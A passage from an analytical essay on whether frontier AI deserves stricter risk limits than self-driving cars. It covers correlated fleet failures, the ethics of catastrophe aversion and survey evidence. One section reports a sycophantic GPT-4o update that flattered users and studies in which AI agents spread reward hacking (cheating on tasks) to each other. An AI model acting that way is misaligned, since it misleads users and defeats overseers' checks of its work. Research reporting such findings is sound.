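| Vulnerable vehicles | Deaths at 1 in 4,500 | Deaths at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One carmaker's US sales in one year (3 million) | 670 | 3,000 |
| A fifth of all US vehicles (54 million) | 12,000 | 54,000 |
| All US vehicles (270 million) | 60,000 | 270,000 |

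The bottom row is close to the upper limit and very unlikely. Consumer Watchdog itself points out that carmakers' systems differ enough for an attack on one make to fail on others, and that no carmaker had a fifth of the American market. The middle row is more relevant to a future in which most cars drive themselves and one company supplies many of them. At the higher rate, more people could die in a single afternoon than died on American roads in all of 2024.

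Today's robotaxi fleets are far too small for an attack to kill thousands of people. If all 1,000 of Wuhan's driverless cars were on the road during an attack, the higher rate would imply about 14 deaths. The true number could be several times larger, with no driver to grab the wheel, but it would still not approach thousands.

*Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, from the think tank RAND, concludes that the probability of hacking attacks on autonomous vehicles could be low but the stakes high, and that insurers may be unable to cover some large attacks. In January 2025 the American government addressed part of the problem by banning the import and sale of connected vehicles with certain hardware or software from companies linked to China or Russia (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains*, 2025). The law firm Lewis Brisbois attributes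 the ban to the danger that someone could extract data from the vehicles or manipulate them remotely (*BIS Issues Rule Barring Import & Sale of Certain Connected Vehicle Technologies*, 2025).

The ban covers only passenger vehicles and applies to software from model year 2027 and most hardware from model year 2030, according to JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*. It does not protect against a criminal who hacks an American-made fleet, or against a mistake in an update. Vivek and colleagues suggest splitting a city's connected cars among separate networks, which would help whoever the attacker was. With 20 networks, an attack on any one of them would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the street grid.

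### How one model's failures could spread

All copies of a frontier model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update was a common-cause failure on a scale that no vehicle fleet could match, although nobody knows how much harm it did.

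Switching to another company's model may offer less protection than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. However, a shared wrong answer on a test does not imply a shared tendency to do something dangerous.

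Bad behaviour can also spread between AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop them, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

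In the worked example with 100,000 vehicles, one failure only doubled the chance of another, but this multiplied the standard deviation by ten. Vaid's gap is much larger, at 22-fold. The agents were cheating on assigned tasks, so the experiments show that a fault can spread through a group, but not that the result would be lethal. Still, companies increasingly use agents in large teams, and safety estimates based on testing agents individually would miss this effect.

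People can also misuse a model at scale. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believed to be Chinese state-sponsored used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, so a small team could pursue many targets at once, and a handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic was able to ban the accounts because the attackers were using Claude through the company's own service.

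Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer correct every copy. It can publish a safer version but cannot make people delete the old one, whereas Waymo can correct every car it owns. To examine this danger before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It still did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. That was reassuring about gpt-oss, but models have become much more capable since.

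Some of the most feared outcomes of frontier AI would not require correlated failures. If one copy of a model failed once and helped someone make a contagious pathogen, the deaths would be correlated because the disease would spread from person to person, even if every other copy worked perfectly. A car crash, by contrast, kills only people in or near the vehicles involved.

### Harm to one user at a time

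Frontier models also cause harms that look more like traffic accidents. In August 2025, a California couple sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan it, which the company disputes. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that came to 1.2 million people. ChatGPT presumably didn't put most of them in danger, and it may have helped some, but a small change in how it responds could affect many lives.

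These cases are separate tragedies, but they all involve one model. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about self-harm, an updated version of GPT-5 responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Such an update changes the risk for every user at once, much like the good and bad years in the worked example. If developers reported such harms, a regulator could track them with the methods it uses for road deaths.

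No AI model has yet caused civilisation-wide harm. The belief that a future model might do so rests on arguments about what such models could do and on expert forecasts like those Saeri and colleagues collected. Such forecasts are hard to check, but the lack of a past catastrophe is weak evidence against them because the models are new and improving rapidly.

### How far the contrast holds

Taken literally, the first premise is wrong about vehicles, because their failures are correlated. The evidence for this is stronger than for frontier models, since whole groups of cars have stopped in public. But those events did little harm. No deaths were reported in Wuhan or San Francisco, and ordinary crashes, which are mostly independent, still account for nearly all the danger on the road.

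The premise is more defensible as a claim about the size of the worst case. At Consumer Watchdog's more pessimistic rate, a hack of every vehicle in the United States would kill about 270,000 people, and an attack limited to one company's vehicles would kill far fewer. A pandemic could kill many millions, and a permanent loss of control over AI might kill everyone. Nobody has identified a comparable limit on the deaths frontier models could cause. But these frontier harms are forecasts, so anyone who doubts that models will be able to cause them should also doubt the contrast.

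A fleet attack that killed 3,000 people would have 60 times the smallest death toll that counts as a catastrophe under California's frontier law. If society should give extra weight to large simultaneous losses, it should do so for vehicle fleets too. That would be a reason to restrict how many vehicles can depend on the same network, update or group of remote staff, but it would not justify stricter limits on the ordinary crash rate.

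## Is it rational to weigh one large disaster more than many small accidents?

A government can give one large disaster more weight than many small accidents without contradicting itself, but it will then sometimes choose a policy under which more people die on average, or even one that raises everybody's chance of dying. The more convincing reasons for fearing disasters concern what a society loses besides lives, such as its hospitals or its leaders. A planner can count those losses without giving extra weight to the number of deaths.

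### Defining catastrophe aversion

Suppose one policy will certainly kill ten people, while another has an even chance of killing nobody or killing 20. Expected deaths are ten either way, but the second policy moves probability from the middle to the extremes, which economists call a mean-preserving spread. Rheinberger and Treich call the more spread-out risk the more catastrophic one. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers the less catastrophic risk, a catastrophe-accepting planner prefers the more catastrophic one, and a neutral planner is indifferent. An averse planner considers the whole range of outcomes rather than only minimising the largest possible loss.

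Researchers often measure catastrophe aversion by giving an outcome with N deaths the weight N^g, where g is the aversion exponent, then multiplying each weight by the outcome's probability and adding up the results. If g is 1, the total is expected deaths. If g is above 1, doubling the deaths more than doubles the weight, so the planner is catastrophe-averse. If g is below 1, the planner is catastrophe-accepting.

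Sunstein's three problems each have 200 expected deaths, but their weights diverge quickly as g moves away from 1.

| Problem | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 4 | 200 | 9,146 | 40 billion |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 60 | 200 | 663 | 80,000 |
| 200 deaths for certain | 69 | 200 | 577 | 40,000 |

With any exponent above 1, the unlikely disaster takes priority over the certain loss, as Sunstein thinks it should. But the disaster counts as 16 times as bad as the certain loss with an exponent of 1.2, and a million times as bad with an exponent of 2. A planner who shares Sunstein's ranking therefore still has to decide how much extra to spend on preventing the disaster.

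By the same arithmetic, a planner with an exponent of 2 would put the family of four on separate planes, contrary to Schelling's advice. Flying together has a weight of ¼ × 4² = 4, while the one certain death on four planes has a weight of 1.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, does not settle the exponent, since a planner can rank policies consistently with any positive value. Rheinberger and Treich observe that climate economists usually treat society as one person who dislikes large swings in consumption, and so presume that it should also be averse to catastrophe. The case for such aversion is weaker for deaths than for money. A second million dollars usually does less for someone than the first, which is a good reason to refuse a double-or-nothing bet, but the thousandth victim of an explosion loses as much as the first.

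The theory also limits how much a planner should sacrifice to prevent an unlikely disaster. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, show that the upper limit, as a share of utility, is proportional to the disaster's probability. If the worst possible outcome is the loss of all utility, with a probability of one in 1,000, the planner should give up at most 0.1% of utility to prevent it.

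### Totals or single accidents?

A planner could apply the weight to each accident or to the total number of deaths. Suppose a thousand crashes are certain to kill one person each, and an explosion is certain to kill a thousand people. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion in terms of total deaths, so neither case is more catastrophic, because the total is 1,000 in both. The explosion is the more catastrophic risk only when the number of deaths is uncertain, as in the earlier example of a village next to a chemical works.

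If a planner weighs the total number of deaths, unrelated deaths can affect how two options compare. Suppose the planner squares the number of deaths in a year and compares ten certain deaths with a 10% chance of 100. If nobody else dies that year, the gamble is ten times as bad as the certain loss. But if the planner also counts the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024, the gamble adds only about 0.1% more to the expected squared total than the certain loss does. The planner's apparently strong aversion to the gamble almost disappears because of car crashes that neither option affects.

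Weighing each accident separately avoids this problem, but it can lead to more deaths. If an accident's weight is its death toll raised to the power of 1.2, an explosion that kills 1,000 people has the same weight as 3,981 accidents that kill one person each. A planner using this rule would let 3,900 people die in such accidents to prevent the explosion.

Catastrophe aversion does not guarantee that limits tighten as risks become more catastrophic. In Rheinberger and Treich's model, a planner can pay to make losses smaller, and an averse planner spends more than a neutral one. But if the same expected losses become more catastrophic, the averse planner may spend either more or less, depending on exactly how the planner weights losses of different sizes.

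### Two people and a coin

Economists who study social choice ask what a planner's attitude to disasters should be, given more basic ideas about welfare and fairness. Rheinberger and Treich compare several answers using two people and a coin toss. Each person's welfare is 1 if they live and 0 if they die. There are three possible policies:

- Shared fate: both live if the coin lands heads, and both die if it lands tails.
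- Random victim: exactly one person dies, and the coin decides which.
- Named victim: the second person dies however the coin lands.

The expected number of deaths is one in every case, but five welfare functions (formulas for scoring policies) rank the cases differently. Three use a function φ that gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. The square root does this because it rises steeply near zero and then flattens.

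- A utilitarian adds up everyone's expected welfare.
- An ex ante prioritarian works out each person's expected welfare before the coin toss, applies φ to it and adds up the results.
- An ex post prioritarian applies φ to the welfare each person ends up with, adds up the results for each side of the coin and takes the average.
- Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, first asks what level of welfare, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal outcome. The formula for two people is φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁) + φ(u₂))/2], where u₁ and u₂ are their welfare levels. The planner then averages this level over the possible outcomes.
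- Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, multiply instead of adding. Their formula is [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)]/ε, again averaged over the outcomes, where ε is a number that the planner chooses.

With the square root as φ, the scores are as follows. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Welfare function | Shared fate | Random victim | Named victim |
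|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bommier and Zuber, ε = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Bommier and Zuber, ε = −0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |

Utilitarianism and both forms of prioritarianism are neutral between a shared fate and a random victim. Ex ante prioritarianism ranks only the case of a named victim as worse, because that person had no chance of surviving. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is also neutral, because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life.

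Fleurbaey's planner prefers the shared fate, in which everyone lives or everyone dies, because a death is worse when it leaves one person much worse off than another. The shared fate also has the best chance of killing nobody. If 1,000 people face a one-in-1,000 risk of all dying together, there is a 99.9% chance that everyone lives. That chance is about 37% if their risks are independent, and zero if one of them is certain to die. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that a hazard that is certain to kill someone is less acceptable than one that may well kill nobody.

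Only Bommier and Zuber's formula can produce catastrophe aversion here, and only if the planner makes ε positive. The formula can therefore represent the attitude, but it gives no reason to adopt it. It also gives the random victim and the named victim the same score, so a planner who uses it considers the size of a disaster but not whether everyone had an equal chance of surviving.

The formula does solve the problem of unrelated deaths. Including someone whom neither policy affects multiplies the same part of the formula by the same number under both policies, so their ranking doesn't change. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that rankings from functions like Fleurbaey's can be independent of the welfare of people who have already died only if the functions are utilitarian or take a special multiplicative form.

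But if each death counts 1 + ε times as much as the one before, the weights grow exponentially. If ε is one in a million, a coach crash that kills 20 people gets almost no extra weight, and the millionth death counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. The billionth would count more by a factor with over 400 digits. It is hard to find a value of ε that gives sensible answers for both a car crash and a global pandemic.

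### Equal risks

Catastrophe aversion also conflicts with spreading risk evenly. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that a planner who prefers equal individual risks must be willing to gamble on the number of deaths, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) illustrates this with a choice between two risks to a population of N people. Either exactly one of them, not yet identified, is certain to die, or each has an independent 1/N chance of dying. A catastrophe-averse planner would choose the certain death, whereas a planner with Keeney's preference for equity would choose the independent risks.

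Suppose two people face independent risks of death, one 50% and the other 25%, so the chance that both die is 12.5%. A planner then moves risk from the first person to the second until each has a 37.5% chance of dying. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the chance that both die rises to 14.1%. Since expected deaths stay at 0.75, the chance that nobody dies must rise too. Equalising the risks has therefore produced a mean-preserving spread in the number of deaths.

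Keeney assumed that individual risks are independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) drop that assumption and find that the conflict between catastrophe aversion and risk equity can disappear. The table shows the result of equalising the same two risks under different correlations.

| Individual risks | Correlation | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
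|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 0 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 37.5% each | 0 | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| 37.5% each | −0.6 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 37.5% each | 1 | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

With a correlation of −0.6, the risks are more equal than before and the outcome is less catastrophic. Bernard and colleagues derive the critical correlation above which equalising makes things more catastrophic. If the original risks p₁ and p₂ are independent, and the planner moves an amount δ from the first person to the second, it is

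ρ* = −δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ) / √[q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)],

where q₁ and q₂ are the new risks. Here ρ* is −1/15, so even a slight tendency for one person's death to protect the other is enough to remove the conflict.

Technologies sometimes work that way. If a company corrects its whole fleet after the first fatal crash, one death lowers everyone else's risk. But Bernard and colleagues give an example of the opposite effect. They imagine a navigation system that equalises the risk of an accident by making up for differences in driving skill, but has a bug that makes it fail in every car on the same day. The system would make risks more equal but also more correlated, so a catastrophic number of deaths would be more likely.

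With more than two people, correlations between pairs are not enough to tell which risk is more catastrophic. In one example with three people, every pair is uncorrelated both before and after the planner equalises two people's risks of death. The chance that all three die falls from 12.5% to zero, while the chance that exactly two die rises from 31% to 75%. The variance in the number of deaths increases, but neither distribution of deaths is a mean-preserving spread of the other.

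For everyday risks, Keeney's conflict is also very small. Suppose half of all Americans had twice the average yearly risk of dying on the road, which is 1 in 8,700, and the other half had none. If deaths were independent, the variance in the yearly toll would be only about 0.01% lower than with equal risks. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.001 among 100,000 vehicles multiplied the variance by about 100. A regulator who wants to prevent large disasters will therefore achieve far more by breaking up common causes of failure than by concentrating risk on fewer people.

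Fairness can mean other things besides equal risk. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six principles of equity for two people and worked out which are compatible with each other. Fleurbaey's planner cares about equal outcomes, and Keeney's about equal chances. Both concerns count against catastrophe aversion, so it cannot be defended as fair in either of these senses.

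### When everyone prefers the shared risk

In the coin-toss cases, each person has a 50% chance of dying whether they share a fate or one of them is a random victim, so someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer either policy. If the chance that both die together fell to 26%, both people would choose the shared fate. But a catastrophe-averse planner who squares the number of deaths would calculate an expected harm of 0.26 × 2² = 1.04 for the shared fate and 1 for the random victim. That planner would choose the random victim, almost doubling each person's risk.

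This choice violates the ex ante Pareto principle, according to which society should prefer one policy to another if everyone does, given the risks they face beforehand. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a planner who follows this principle, and whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory, must rank policies by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Correlation between people's risks does not affect this sum. Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2018) therefore point out in *Aggregate Risk and the Pareto Principle* that such a planner cannot favor or disfavor risks because they are shared.

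Fleurbaey rejects the principle because people's agreement may depend on their ignorance. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing between two units of welfare each and a coin toss that gives one of them four units and the other nothing. Both may be indifferent before the toss. But the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing, and that person would have objected if they had known the result. A planner may therefore give priority to the eventual loser and choose the equal split.

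This argument does not support catastrophe aversion. When people share the same fate, nobody gains at another's expense, and knowing how the coin would land would not make them disagree. Fleurbaey therefore keeps the Pareto principle for risks that everyone shares equally. In the example with a 26% risk, this planner would choose the safer policy that both people want.

Al-Najjar and Pomatto's answer is more favourable to catastrophe aversion. They apply the Pareto principle only when individual risks are independent. With two further conditions, one of which requires impartiality between groups of equal size, this implies that options for large populations should be ranked by averaging everyone's welfare in each outcome, applying an increasing function to the average, and taking the expected value. The function doesn't affect the ranking when risks are independent, because the average is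 then almost certain in advance. Shared risks make the average uncertain, and a function that flattens out as welfare rises penalises that uncertainty.

If this function is the square root, independent 50% risks of death have a value of √0.5, or about 0.71, compared with only 0.5 for a shared 50% risk. Even a shared 30% risk, with a value of 0.7, is slightly worse than independent 50% risks. The planner would still overrule everyone's wishes by choosing the independent risks, but only because the 30% risk is shared.

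Such a rule suits the case for stricter frontier limits. A regulator could follow people's own preferences about ordinary crashes, which are mostly independent, and be more cautious about an AI model that might harm everyone at once. An earlier model by Al-Najjar and Pomatto also supports precautions that penalise correlated risks. However, their later conditions allow the function either to steepen or to flatten out, and a planner whose function steepens would prefer shared risks. The second premise, that large simultaneous losses deserve extra weight, therefore needs a further reason to choose a function that flattens out.

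People may also care about more than their own survival. Al-Najjar and Pomatto assume, as most economic models do, that each person's utility depends only on what happens to that person, though they acknowledge that this assumption may be inappropriate in some contexts. If everyone in a town would rather face a slightly higher personal risk than a small chance that the whole town dies, a planner who accepts that trade is following their wishes, and the Pareto principle does not rule it out.

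### What else a disaster destroys

The possible loss of a whole community is a serious reason to fear an explosion at the chemical works more than household accidents with the same expected deaths. The village next to the works would carry on after a household accident, but an explosion would end its school, its traditions and perhaps its dialect. A larger disaster could destroy a government or prevent future generations from existing, which is also a serious reason to fear it more.

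They are also reasons that a neutral planner can accept. The planner could count a disaster's total harm as N + H(N), where N is the number of deaths and H(N) is the further harm, measured in equivalent deaths. The explosion is then worse because it causes more total harm, even though each death has the same weight.

On this view, it makes sense for the President and Vice President to fly separately. If each flight has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing, the expected number of leaders killed is 0.002 whether they travel together or apart. But the chance of losing both is one in 1,000 if they share a flight and one in a million if they don't. Separate flights are therefore the better choice if the planner thinks losing both leaders would do the country more than twice the damage of losing one.

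Rescue capacity works in a similar way. Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 100 badly injured people at a time, and that a tenth of treated patients die but half of untreated ones do. If 1,000 people are injured over a year, 100 will die. If all 1,000 are injured at once, 10 treated patients and 450 untreated ones will die. The simultaneous accident kills 360 more people, and an accurate estimate of expected deaths already includes them. A planner who then raised the 460 deaths to a power above 1 would need a separate reason.

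Counting harms beyond the deaths themselves can also favour a shared fate. Schelling's family is certain to have three bereaved survivors if it flies on four planes, and will have none if it flies on one. If each bereavement counts as a tenth of a death, the expected harm is 1.3 on four planes and 1 on one plane. A neutral planner can therefore agree with Schelling that the family should fly together and still keep the President and Vice President apart. If the planner counted only deaths, no single aversion exponent would justify both choices.

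To test whether the number of people killed at once matters in itself, we need a case in which the deaths cause no further harm. Suppose 1,000 hermits live on separate islands, with no friends, relatives or shared institutions, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying this year. Would it be worse if that risk came from a single event that would kill them all than if their risks were independent? Only someone who thinks it would be worse is averse to large death tolls as such, and they must explain why one hermit's death makes another's worse when neither knows the other exists.

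Fleurbaey thinks the appeal of avoiding catastrophes comes from the worry that a disaster in one generation will endanger the next, and calls this appeal an "illusion" once the planner has counted everyone, including future people. This explanation fits a disaster that leaves later generations poorer better than it fits extinction, because Fleurbaey's model has a fixed population, while extinction would prevent future people from existing. A planner then has to decide how much it matters that those people never live, which is a different question from how much weight to give simultaneous deaths.

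A defender of the exponent can reply that setting it above 1 is a useful stand-in for further harms that nobody can fully list in advance. Planners sometimes use rough adjustments of this sort. Rheinberger and Treich report that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued human extinction at $336 quadrillion by counting 12 billion lives at $28 million each, a figure he deliberately inflated to reflect the horror of extinction. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million per life when Rheinberger and Treich wrote.

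But a stand-in for further harms should roughly match them in size. With an exponent of 1.2, each death in a coach crash that kills 20 people counts 1.8 times as much as a death in a crash that kills one. A country's institutions easily survive coach crashes, so it is hard to see what further harm would justify nearly doubling the weight. The same exponent gives each death in a disaster that kills a million people about 16 times the weight of a death in an accident that kills one. That could be far too little if the disaster brought down a government, or far too much if it did not.

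Counting harms beyond deaths directly would also distinguish between disasters that kill the same number of people. A hacked vehicle fleet that killed 3,000 people in one afternoon would overwhelm some hospitals, but the United States would keep functioning. An attack planned with a frontier model's help might kill as many people and also cut off a region's electricity for months. The second disaster would justify a stricter limit even for a planner who gives every death equal weight.

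## Do people want large disasters weighted more heavily?

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers noticed that people tolerated everyday hazards but worried a great deal about possible reactor disasters, and inferred that society must be averse to catastrophe. When researchers later asked people to choose between large and small accidents, most answers contradicted this inference. Recent polls show that people want very low risks from advanced AI, but they could want this even if they gave every death the same weight.

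### Nineteen results on choices about lives

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people made choices about other people's lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

Jones-Lee and Loomes asked this question most directly, in a 1995 survey of 222 people about the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% preferred preventing large accidents.

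Slovic and colleagues found much the same in 1984. They asked several hundred students whether to reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

Rheinberger's 2010 study of road accidents measured this preference by asking participants to choose between scenarios that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people they killed. Their choices implied an aversion exponent of 0.84, so an accident with six deaths had the same weight as about 4.5 accidents with one death each. The scenarios involved only one to six deaths a year, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the same people would weigh a thousand deaths, let alone a million.

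Officials seem to be more averse to large disasters than the public. In 2012, Carlsson and colleagues asked both groups about road safety in Sweden. The public preferred to prevent frequent single-death accidents rather than large ones. Among public administrators, about 40% shared this preference, about 40% preferred to prevent the large accidents, and the rest had no preference.

In 1991, Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French officials what probability of an accident with 100 deaths would be as bad as a 10% chance of one with ten deaths. An official who counted only expected deaths would answer 1%, and one with an exponent of 2 would answer 0.1%. The officials' answers to this and a similar question about 1,000 deaths showed strong catastrophe aversion. However, they were responsible for local safety, and Rheinberger and Treich suspect they had other constraints in mind. For example,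 a disaster might end an official's career when scattered accidents would not.

The other two results that show aversion are also doubtful. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) studied what people would pay to reduce deaths from fossil fuel and nuclear power. Respondents focused on how many people a nuclear accident would kill and neglected its probability. Someone who ignores probability would pay as much to prevent a one-in-a-million disaster as an equally deadly one-in-a-thousand disaster, and no aversion exponent would justify that.

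Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked 118 people to choose between sacrificing one unidentified person to save 99 others and letting all 100 face independent 1% risks of death. One hundred of the 118 respondents approved of the sacrifice. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

Some of the 13 results on the other side are weak too. Keller and Sarin also described 100 islanders who needed a scarce serum. If everyone got the same dose, each would have a 10% chance of dying. If only the 50 northerners got it, at double the dose, their risk would be 5% and the southerners' 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable, but the difference in standard deviation (3.00 deaths versus 2.96) is almost certainly too small to have influenced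 participants. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers matched the choices almost perfectly.

Fifteen of the 19 results concern at most 1,000 deaths. Of the four that concern more, Itaoka's shows catastrophe aversion and the other three show acceptance. One of those three is Sunstein's, with scenarios of up to 200 million deaths. Sunstein would give the largest disaster priority, but the rankings in that study showed the opposite preference.

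### Possible causes

The wording of a question can reverse the majority's answer. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two government programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. The second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the descriptions mentioned only deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when they mentioned only lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome.

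When Druckman (2001) stated both the lives saved and the deaths, 43% chose the certain outcome, compared with 68% when the question mentioned only lives saved and 23% when it mentioned only deaths. One explanation is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Yeo reports in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* that David Mandel found the effect of wording disappeared once the question specified what would happen to everyone. Questions about accidents usually mention only deaths, the wording that most favours the gamble, so the surveys may overstate how many people accept catastrophes.

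Another cause may be numbness to large numbers. Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues (1997) asked people to evaluate life-saving programmes and found that the number saved made little difference when many more people were at risk. They called this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the way a candle noticeably brightens a dark room but hardly affects a sunlit one. If a thousand deaths do not feel ten times as bad as a hundred, people will choose as though their exponent were below 1.

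Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread explains why Itaoka found aversion to nuclear accidents, which are rare and beyond an individual's control, while Rheinberger found acceptance of road accidents, which are familiar and partly within a driver's control. On this view, people might fear an AI disaster as they fear a reactor accident, which would help explain public support for strict limits on frontier AI. Such dread would not support the argument's fourth premise, which calls for one rule for both technologies, because people who dread only some hazards are applying two rules.

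Many people also dislike singling out victims. If a policy is certain to kill someone, choosing it can feel like condemning that person, whereas a gamble leaves some hope that everyone will survive. This could explain why people prefer a gamble to a certain loss. It doesn't explain the answers about the Underground, where the deaths were certain either way. Accountability may matter more in that case. In Rheinberger's study, participants said a planner should answer for repeated small accidents but regarded rare large ones as bad luck.

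Slovic and colleagues concluded in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that no formula based only on the number of deaths is justified, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. The robotaxi failure in Wuhan fits this idea. It killed no one, so a formula that raises the number of deaths to a power would have given it no weight, yet it led to a long freeze on new licences.

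### When participants bear the risk

The surveys above asked people to decide for others. Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, instead had 841 students play a computer game in which they chose where to live. One village was safe. In a second, a disaster struck in one round out of 100 and hit 90% of the houses. In a third, disasters struck ten times as often but hit only 9% of the houses. A house in either risky village therefore had a 0.9% chance of damage per round. Players whose house was damaged lost points that counted towards a small cash bonus.

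Players were more likely to move away after a large disaster than after a small one. Over the whole game, however, they chose the two risky villages about equally often. When all three villages paid the same on average, players chose the village with large disasters 30% of the time and the one with small disasters 29%. When the risky villages paid less, the shares were 23% and 25%. Recent disasters affected players' choices, but players showed no lasting preference between the two patterns of risk, so a poll taken just after a disaster might overstate how much extra weight people want disasters to have.

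Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, tested whether people mind a risk more when others share it. Each of 91 participants, mostly students in Rome, had €20 and a 5% chance of losing it. In one condition, a separate random draw decided whether each person lost the money, while in the other a single draw decided it for everyone in the session. Participants would pay €2.21 on average to remove the individual risk, but only €1.92 to remove the shared one. Hoping that someone else would pay cannot explain the lower amount, because each payment protected only the person who made it.

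The difference is 13%, and losing €20 alongside classmates is very different from dying in a pandemic. But Rheinberger and Treich describe a similar result by Friedl and colleagues (2014), who found that people would pay more for insurance against independent losses than against correlated ones. Neither experiment suggests that people will pay extra to avoid a loss because others would suffer it too.

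Yeo criticizes the older surveys for a different reason: they asked what people preferred, not what they thought was right. Someone might believe that a captain ought to attempt a risky rescue and still be too squeamish to choose it. Yeo asked 200 people about a captain who can either save 45 of 50 stranded people for certain or take a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving none. For some participants, the choice was instead between saving five people for certain and taking a 10% chance of saving all 50. Another 200 people considered a release of toxic gas with the same numbers. Participants could answer that one option was morally required or that either was permissible.

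In both the rescue and the gas case, the least popular answer was that the certain option was morally required, the answer that corresponds to catastrophe aversion. But about half the participants failed an attention check, and among the 201 who remained, the differences between the three answers could have been due to chance. Yeo did not test very small probabilities of very large losses, the case that matters most for frontier AI.

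### How bad people think extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to find out whether people regard extinction, the extreme case of a large disaster, as different in kind. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted his question for surveys in Britain and the United States. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity as worse, and one that kills everyone as the worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the first step, from no catastrophe to 80% dead, was a greater loss than the second, from 80% dead to everyone dead.

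| Version of the question | Second step is worse, UK | Second step is worse, US |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors would have a long and very happy future | 77% | 67% |

The basic version is a weak test of catastrophe aversion. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so anyone who only counts deaths will think the first step is worse. So will someone with an aversion exponent of 2, who would assign it 64% of the total harm. The second step becomes worse only when the exponent exceeds about 3.1. The other versions are more informative because they show that many people change their answer when they think about the future that extinction would prevent. That supports the argument's third premise,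 about irreversible losses, more than its second.

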